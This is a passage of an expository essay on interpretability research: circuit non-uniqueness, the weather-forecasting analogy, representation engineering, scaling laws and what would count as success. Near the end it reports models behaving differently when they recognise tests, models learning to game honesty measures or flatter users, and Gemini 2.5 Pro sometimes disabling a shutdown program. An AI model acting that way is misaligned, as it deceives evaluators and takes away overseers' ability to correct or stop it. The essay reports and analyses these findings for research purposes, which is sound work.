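The same study used its explanation to predict the effect of a new kind of training. If a model reasons silently with representations of what it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. The team trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when it was not interrupted, although the team had not trained it in those situations. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the list, and removing the representations of these words undid most of the improvement. This suggests that the training worked mostly through those representations and not in some other way.

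Lindsey and colleagues also tested the addition features on text unlike the original prompt. They found the "6 + 9" feature active in a list of academic references, where Haiku had to complete the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 + 9" changed the output to 1998, as the explanation predicts. However, the team found this text by searching for places where the feature was active, and that search could not reveal cases where the network adds a 6 and a 9 in some other way.

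More systematic tests have been less encouraging. Most of them concern circuits, which are small subsets of a network's parts and connections that reproduce its behaviour on a task. In one common task, the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different versions of the same task, for example with three people instead of two, across 136 pairs of versions from four tasks in three models. A circuit found on one version often failed on the other. In some pairs neither circuit worked on the other version, which suggests that the network uses different mechanisms for what looks to people like a single task.

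Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using six tasks and five models. Circuits built from large parts, such as whole blocks of neurons, were very consistent for a given task. Disabling a task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task, but disabling a different task's circuit reduced it by about as much. These parts resemble the 1,560 transistors that every game needed. Circuits built from individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent.

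Neither study tests Anthropic's features, and a circuit built from them might transfer better. But both show that a successful intervention on the original prompts is not enough to establish how a model performs a task in general.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues examined whether the tests used in this research single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

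A network can compute XOR in several ways. It can first check whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then combine the results to get "A or B, but not both". It can also compute "A without B, or B without A". An explanation has to identify which method the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

Some researchers look for the circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had 535.8 possible interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total. Even one neuron can have two interpretations. For example, if its activity equals the number of inputs that are 1, it computes OR when we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", and AND when we count only activity above 1.5. The connections to other neurons rule out some of these interpretations, but usually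 not all.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a choice of neurons, they run the network on one input, give those neurons the activity they had on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm requires. For example, when both inputs to "A or B, but not both" are 1, OR and AND are both 1, so the output is 0. Replacing AND's value with the 0 it has when only one input is 1 should change the output to 1. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on their example. Both passed every such test, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

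Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for the second approach from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced these numbers, but choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. The team concludes that current tests do not guarantee a unique explanation, and that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

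Recent studies still find more than one circuit for the same behaviour in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds this in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but leaves open whether it is also true of circuits made of features. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

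### How far the comparison with rivers goes

These results closely resemble equifinality in river models. In both cases, more demanding evidence, such as soil probe measurements or training a network on several functions, reduces the number of candidate explanations.

But a catchment has only one set of stores, so if the upper store drains slowly, a model in which it drains quickly is wrong. A network can contain several working circuits at once. Each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR on its own, which doesn't show which of them the complete network relies on. Interventions may not show this either, because language models have backup parts that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, so a part that normally does most of the computation can seem unimportant.

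Hydrologists often lack the measurement that would decide between two models. But when two explanations of a neural network disagree about the effect of an intervention, researchers can carry out the intervention and compare the result with both predictions. They can't do this for every possible intervention, because a large model has too many groups of neurons to check.

### Can several explanations be right?

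One reply to Méloux and colleagues is that researchers need stricter tests, and the theory of causal abstraction offers some. It specifies when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. There has to be a translation from the detailed states to the states of the algorithm such that

translation of (network's next state) = algorithm's next step from (translation of network's current state)

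Running the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then running the algorithm, even after someone has changed the state. The swapping test for XOR checks part of this requirement. Méloux and colleagues point out that the full theory also requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's states, with a causal justification for any omission. They think this could help narrow down the explanations.

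The stricter standard would exclude a circuit that leaves out neurons with a real effect on the output. It would also exclude the graph for 36 + 59, in which unexplained error nodes affect the answer. This standard revives the dispute over completeness that Craver's critics began. If no explanation of a large model can meet it, it cannot help anyone choose between existing explanations.

Another reply is that the explanations may be compatible. An engineer's description of an adder does not conflict with a list of its transistors. Méloux and colleagues tried to rule out such cases by fixing both the behaviour to be explained and the kind of explanation. They count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The second criterion seems too strict, because a network may contain two copies of a mechanism. *Many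 Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits with different structures perform identical functions, and compares this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures do the same job.

Two explanations can attribute different algorithms to a network without conflicting if they describe different neurons. Both accounts of the XOR network correctly predicted the result of every swap. On Woodward's view, each therefore answers some what-if questions correctly, but it would be a mistake to call either the only way the network computes XOR. But if two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong.

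Others take the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. In a dispute described by Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and others warned that an intervention can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use, so a successful result may misrepresent how the network works. Wu and others replied that the explanation in question still allowed prediction and control. That is a reasonable answer for someone who only wants to change "Austin" to "Sacramento", but it is less helpful for predicting the model's output on an unfamiliar prompt with no intervention, because that output depends on the pathways the model actually uses.

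## The proposal to study AI models as meteorologists study weather

Researchers have traced how a language model adds two numbers or names a state capital. But on most prompts their graphs leave out too much, and different circuits may explain the same behaviour. Some people conclude that neurons and circuits are the wrong place to start. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should instead start from large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do.

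### The case against starting from neurons

Hendrycks and Hiscott begin with complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts joined by many weak connections whose effects do not simply add up. Such systems have properties that a small collection of the same parts would lack. Scientists usually study them at a higher level than their individual parts. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain someone's actions neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott regard today's AI models as complex systems and infer that these models will also be hard to reduce to simple mechanisms.

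Hendrycks and Hiscott add that people often cannot explain their own choices. A driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces may not know why, because the choice depended on many small influences she never noticed. A model's reasoning may likewise have no steps that a person could follow, and they call it an assumption that such steps exist. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks do contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, but they too present this as a hypothesis, so researchers have to test it by experiment. The evidence for it is fairly good for addition but poor for the refusals that nobody could trace.

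The next premise is that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind would have to be over a billion times shorter than an advanced model. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if such a short description captured what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

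This argument is convincing for a description of everything a model does, but most explanations cover much less. Murray and Paola used a few rules to explain why rivers braid, though those rules could not reproduce everything a river does. An explanation of why Haiku answers "Austin" can also be short and correct without covering how Haiku translates French.

Finally, a summary keeps common patterns and loses rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that models need much of their complexity for situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that these are often the dangerous ones. If so, a short explanation would be least reliable in the situations that matter most for safety.

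They support the argument with a list of methods that disappointed.

| Method | Early hope | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Generating images that activate one neuron (2015) | The neuron detects one thing, such as whiskers | Neurons often respond to several unrelated things |
| Saliency maps for image classifiers | The map shows what the network has learned to look for | Some maps barely changed when researchers gave layers random weights |
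| Finding sentences that activate one neuron in the language model BERT | The sentences have a clear theme | The theme vanished in another set of texts |
| Tracing a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights (2023) | A group of parts carries out a task | It took months, and the parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly |
| Sparse autoencoders, an earlier way of replacing neurons with features | The features match human concepts | They were worse than a simple method at detecting harmful intent in users' messages |

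The table shows that researchers often believed an explanation too soon, but interpretability research has had some returns. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge them "roughly nonexistent" so far, but Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives counterexamples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to show what an image classifier responds to, and used it to find a more accurate classifier. Later, the discovery of a mechanism that language models use to copy patterns led to better designs for another kind of network.

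### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead, whose basic unit is a pattern of activity across many neurons. In a simple version, researchers run a model on honest and dishonest statements, record the activity of one layer, and subtract the average for dishonest statements from the average for honest ones. The result, called a direction, is a list with one number per neuron.

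Suppose the layer has three neurons, with an average activity of (2, 1, 0) for honest statements and (0, 1, 1) for dishonest ones. The direction is the difference between them, (2, 0, −1). To score a new statement, researchers multiply each neuron's activity by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. The honest average scores 4 and the dishonest average −1. A statement with activity (1, 1, 1) scores 1, slightly closer to the dishonest average. Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to the layer's activity while the model runs, to push its answers towards honesty.

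Hendrycks and Hiscott report using representation engineering to make models more honest, harder to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects, though their essay gives no figures for these results. They also point out that a model's overall behaviour often changes little when someone removes entire layers. They take this as a sign that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

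But their point about rare cases also counts against their own method. If a layer has 10,000 neurons, an honesty score reduces their activity to one number, a more drastic summary than a graph of features. In the three-neuron example, a lie that changed only the middle neuron would not affect the score. A model that misleads someone in a way unlike any of the example statements might go undetected for the same reason. The loss of rare cases is therefore a reason to test every short description on unusual inputs, but not a reason to prefer patterns over circuits.

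### Why meteorologists can ignore molecules

A cubic millimetre of air at sea level contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules. They move at different speeds, but the differences almost entirely cancel out. If N molecules move independently, the random variation in their average speed shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, here to about six parts in a billion. The air therefore has a definite temperature and pressure. Bjerknes's equations relate these averages to each other, so a meteorologist can compute tomorrow's averages from today's without knowing about individual molecules.

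Meteorologists cannot always ignore the smaller scale, because the clouds inside a weather model's grid cell do not average out. Modellers need parameterisations to represent the clouds' effects.

Neurons are also less interchangeable than molecules. Training gives each neuron different connections, so swapping the outgoing weights of two neurons usually changes what a network computes, whereas swapping two similar air molecules doesn't affect the weather. Anthropic's researchers changed Haiku's answer by replacing a small group of Texas features with California ones.

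*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay sceptical of detailed explanations, quotes the ecologist Beckage and colleagues, who think one can roughly predict the mix of species in a whole forest, but perhaps not which tree will fill a particular gap. They suspect that most ecosystems have too few parts, and too many local interactions, for averaging to work as it does in a gas. A language model has billions of weights, but a single answer may depend on a few hundred features, so predicting that answer may be more like predicting which tree will fill the gap.

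Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level where the most general rules hold. Nobody has yet established which level that is for neural networks. A biologist can usually tell whether a question is about molecules or cells, but Nguyen (2026) complains in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that it is often unclear whether to attribute a network's behaviour to single neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data.

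People who study circuits also hope to find larger structures, so they disagree with the proposal's supporters mainly about where to begin. A 2023 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes several such structures that researchers had found in image networks by starting from small parts. It adds that they are much harder to find in language models, where each neuron responds to a mixture of concepts.

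### Scaling laws

Some averages in neural networks do follow simple rules. The best known concern the loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this over a large amount of text. As developers use more computing power for training, the average falls roughly as

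loss = a × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing, and a and α are constants fitted to past models. Similar formulas hold for the amount of training data and the number of weights.

Suppose α is 0.05 and a model has a loss of 3.0. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, reducing it to 2.67. The probability the model typically gives the correct token, e^(−loss), rises from 5.0% to 6.9%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing.

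According to Nguyen, these scaling laws have held across many orders of magnitude, and developers use them to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Researchers are still revising the laws' exact form. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) add in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nobody can reliably calculate α in advance from the data and the network's design. Candidate explanations include the number of dimensions along which the data vary and the way networks pack many concepts into few neurons. For now, a scaling law is like Hodgkin and Huxley's equation for potassium, which fitted the measurements before anyone knew why.

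A low average loss also reveals little about rare failures. If a dangerous fault raises the loss from 3 to 10 on one token in a million, the average rises by 0.000007, which is too little to notice on a graph of the scaling law. The scaling law is the most successful large-scale rule for language models, but it is therefore of little help with the cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

### Towards a theory of deep learning

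Simon and colleagues believe that scaling laws and similar regularities are the beginnings of a physics-like theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe averages over a network's weights, internal activity and performance, and how these change during training.

Among neural networks, the closest counterpart to a gas is one with infinitely many neurons in each layer. If the starting weights shrink in the right way as the layers widen, theorists can describe the neurons as a population instead of tracking each one. One way of shrinking the weights makes the calculation easy, but the neurons' responses then hardly change during training, so the network does not learn new features. Another way lets the network learn features, and it has helped developers choose the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. They can find a good rate on a small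 network and use almost the same one on a much wider network.

Another regularity concerns the loss surface, an imaginary landscape whose height is the loss and whose other dimensions are the weights. Training moves the weights downhill. In a simple valley with curvature c, one step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the lowest point by

1 − ηc

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, each step multiplies the weights' distance from the minimum by −0.5, so they overshoot but end up half as far away. With a curvature of 250, the multiplier is −1.5, and each step takes them further away. Steps diverge when the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, or 200 here. When researchers trained several kinds of network, the greatest curvature rose to about this limit and then stayed there. Theorists later showed that it stops rising because the growing swings push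 the weights towards flatter parts of the surface. The result applies to training that uses all the data at every step, and theorists have only partly extended it to the small random batches that developers normally use.

Simon and colleagues admit that most large-scale measurements of a network follow no known simple law. Researchers have reported that large networks with different designs and training data develop similar representations, but the degree of similarity depends heavily on how it is measured.

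Many people doubt that such a theory is possible, since theorists have worked on neural networks for decades without producing one. Simon and colleagues reply that most major sciences took decades to develop. They add that today's large networks are recent and easy to experiment on, and that they show regularities earlier networks did not.

Even if Simon and colleagues are right, the theory would answer different questions from the ones Hendrycks and Hiscott care about. Simon's group expects it to be too low-level to explain what a network's activity means. They compare the theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They expect the theory and mechanistic interpretability to support each other. For example, a theory of training could show when a concept should correspond to a single direction in a network's activity,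 as representation engineering assumes it does.

### Systems that can be predicted only by running them

Some critics doubt that any theory could predict a large model's behaviour in detail, citing Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to carry out every step, even if you know the rules perfectly. Finding the day of the week 10,000 days after a Monday does have a shortcut, because dividing 10,000 by seven leaves a remainder of 4, which gives Friday without counting through the days.

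*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that advanced AI systems in complicated surroundings are probably irreducible, as many ecosystems seem to be. It concludes that testing a system will predict its behaviour better than studying its circuits. The essay compares circuit research to the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate the brain from its neurons up at a cost of $1.6 billion, and attributes that project's failure to irreducibility. The essay quotes the neuroscientist Peter Dayan calling the large-scale simulation premature, but that leaves open whether it might work later.

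Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a newsletter essay about regulation, quotes Wolfram's argument that training works because it can find any process that performs the task, including irreducible ones that nobody can understand. If he is right, requiring networks to be understandable would make them less capable. Xia's study provides a counterexample on a much smaller problem, in which a river model made of known processes predicted about as well as a neural network.

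Nobody has shown that language models are irreducible, and parts of their behaviour clearly are not. You can predict Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 by adding the numbers. Irreducibility would hardly matter for a single known prompt, because running the model is easy. The difficulty is that there are far too many possible prompts to run them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

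If models are irreducible, no one can work out exactly what they will do on all these prompts, but rougher predictions may still be possible. In a comment on *The limited upside of interpretability*, a reader points out that nobody can predict the individual moves of AlphaZero, a chess program, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The essay says such predictions are possible but likely to be limited in scope. Irreducibility also does not prevent people from explaining a result afterwards, or from rerunning a model with one thing changed.

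Some questions about safety depend on every possible prompt, even though they sound as if a rough answer would be enough. A sample of prompts can show whether a model usually refuses to help build a weapon, but it cannot establish that the model will never help, because one exception among the 10⁹⁴ possible prompts would change the answer.

### When testing changes the behaviour

Forecasting a storm does not change it, so forecasters can expect a method that worked well in the past to keep working. Developers, however, keep retraining their AI models, partly to remove faults that researchers find, so a pattern measured in one version may be missing from the next.

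Training can also make a measurement less trustworthy. Nguyen notes that once developers train a model to score well on a measure, it may learn to exploit the measure. For instance, chatbots trained to please users may learn to agree with them instead of telling the truth. Similarly, a model trained for a high honesty score might learn to mislead people in ways the score does not detect.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not want, fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at noticing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activity linked to this awareness while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. That may not be the rate in normal use, because the direction might also contain something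 that makes the model behave worse.

The method closely resembles representation engineering, and directions taken from sparse autoencoders did not work better. The case therefore supports the tools that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, but it exposes a weakness in their analogy, because AI models can detect that they are being studied and weather cannot.

### What would count as success

One of the most demanding goals comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he imagines a check-up for AI models, similar to an MRI scan, that would very probably reveal many problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025 he bet that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, and he said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He wants to look inside models because a deceptive model's answers are poor evidence, just as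 asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists.

In an early trial, one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Such trials can measure how often a method finds planted faults, though faults that arise by themselves may be harder to find. It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has reached its 2027 goal, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems to compare with those detected. Hendrycks and Hiscott think Amodei's comparison to an MRI favours their approach, because a scan shows which regions of the brain are active but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

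In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. It now picks a safety-relevant task, tries the simplest methods first, and judges methods by how well they do on that task. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how closely the autoencoders reproduced a network's activity. In hindsight, it did not know how close a match it needed or what a closer match would make possible.

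One of the team's cases did not require looking inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told, while solving maths problems, that it would soon be shut down, it sometimes disabled the shutdown program. The reasoning it wrote out before acting suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, rather than trying to survive. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Changing the instructions was an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it gives good evidence about this behaviour in this setting.

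*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. It argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. It cites progress towards simpler circuits that match the network's behaviour more rigorously, including work on sparse networks, in which most connections are zero. One objection is that no person could hold every detail of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network could change the answer, which is hard because language models have backup parts. Researchers could still make progress towards the goal by finding circuits that pass stricter tests on larger models.

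Potts is optimistic about interpretability in general. He disputes the claim that networks are too complex to explain, arguing that they are closed, deterministic systems built by people and so should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite their complexity. His argument is fair for the network itself, but the people and documents that supply its inputs are not a closed system. Nguyen is less sure and thinks some networks may have no description short enough for a person to understand.

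Potts conceded in August 2025 that he had no success story to offer on safety. That year GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, began to flatter users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and standing instructions, without identifying a circuit. Potts would have counted the fix as a success if interpretability had played a meaningful part in it. The Sonnet 4.5 case comes closer to his standard, because researchers showed that the model's perfect test score was misleading by changing its internal activity.

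Research from 2026 gives each side some support. Circuits did not transfer between versions of the same task, which fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism and is a setback for anyone hoping to build a full account from such circuits. Gurnee and colleagues' averaged directions are close to the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Gurnee and colleagues also made a successful prediction about a new kind of training, a test that Google DeepMind's team could accept. But the directions leave most of the network's activity unexplained, so they fall far short of the full understanding the ambitious programme seeks.
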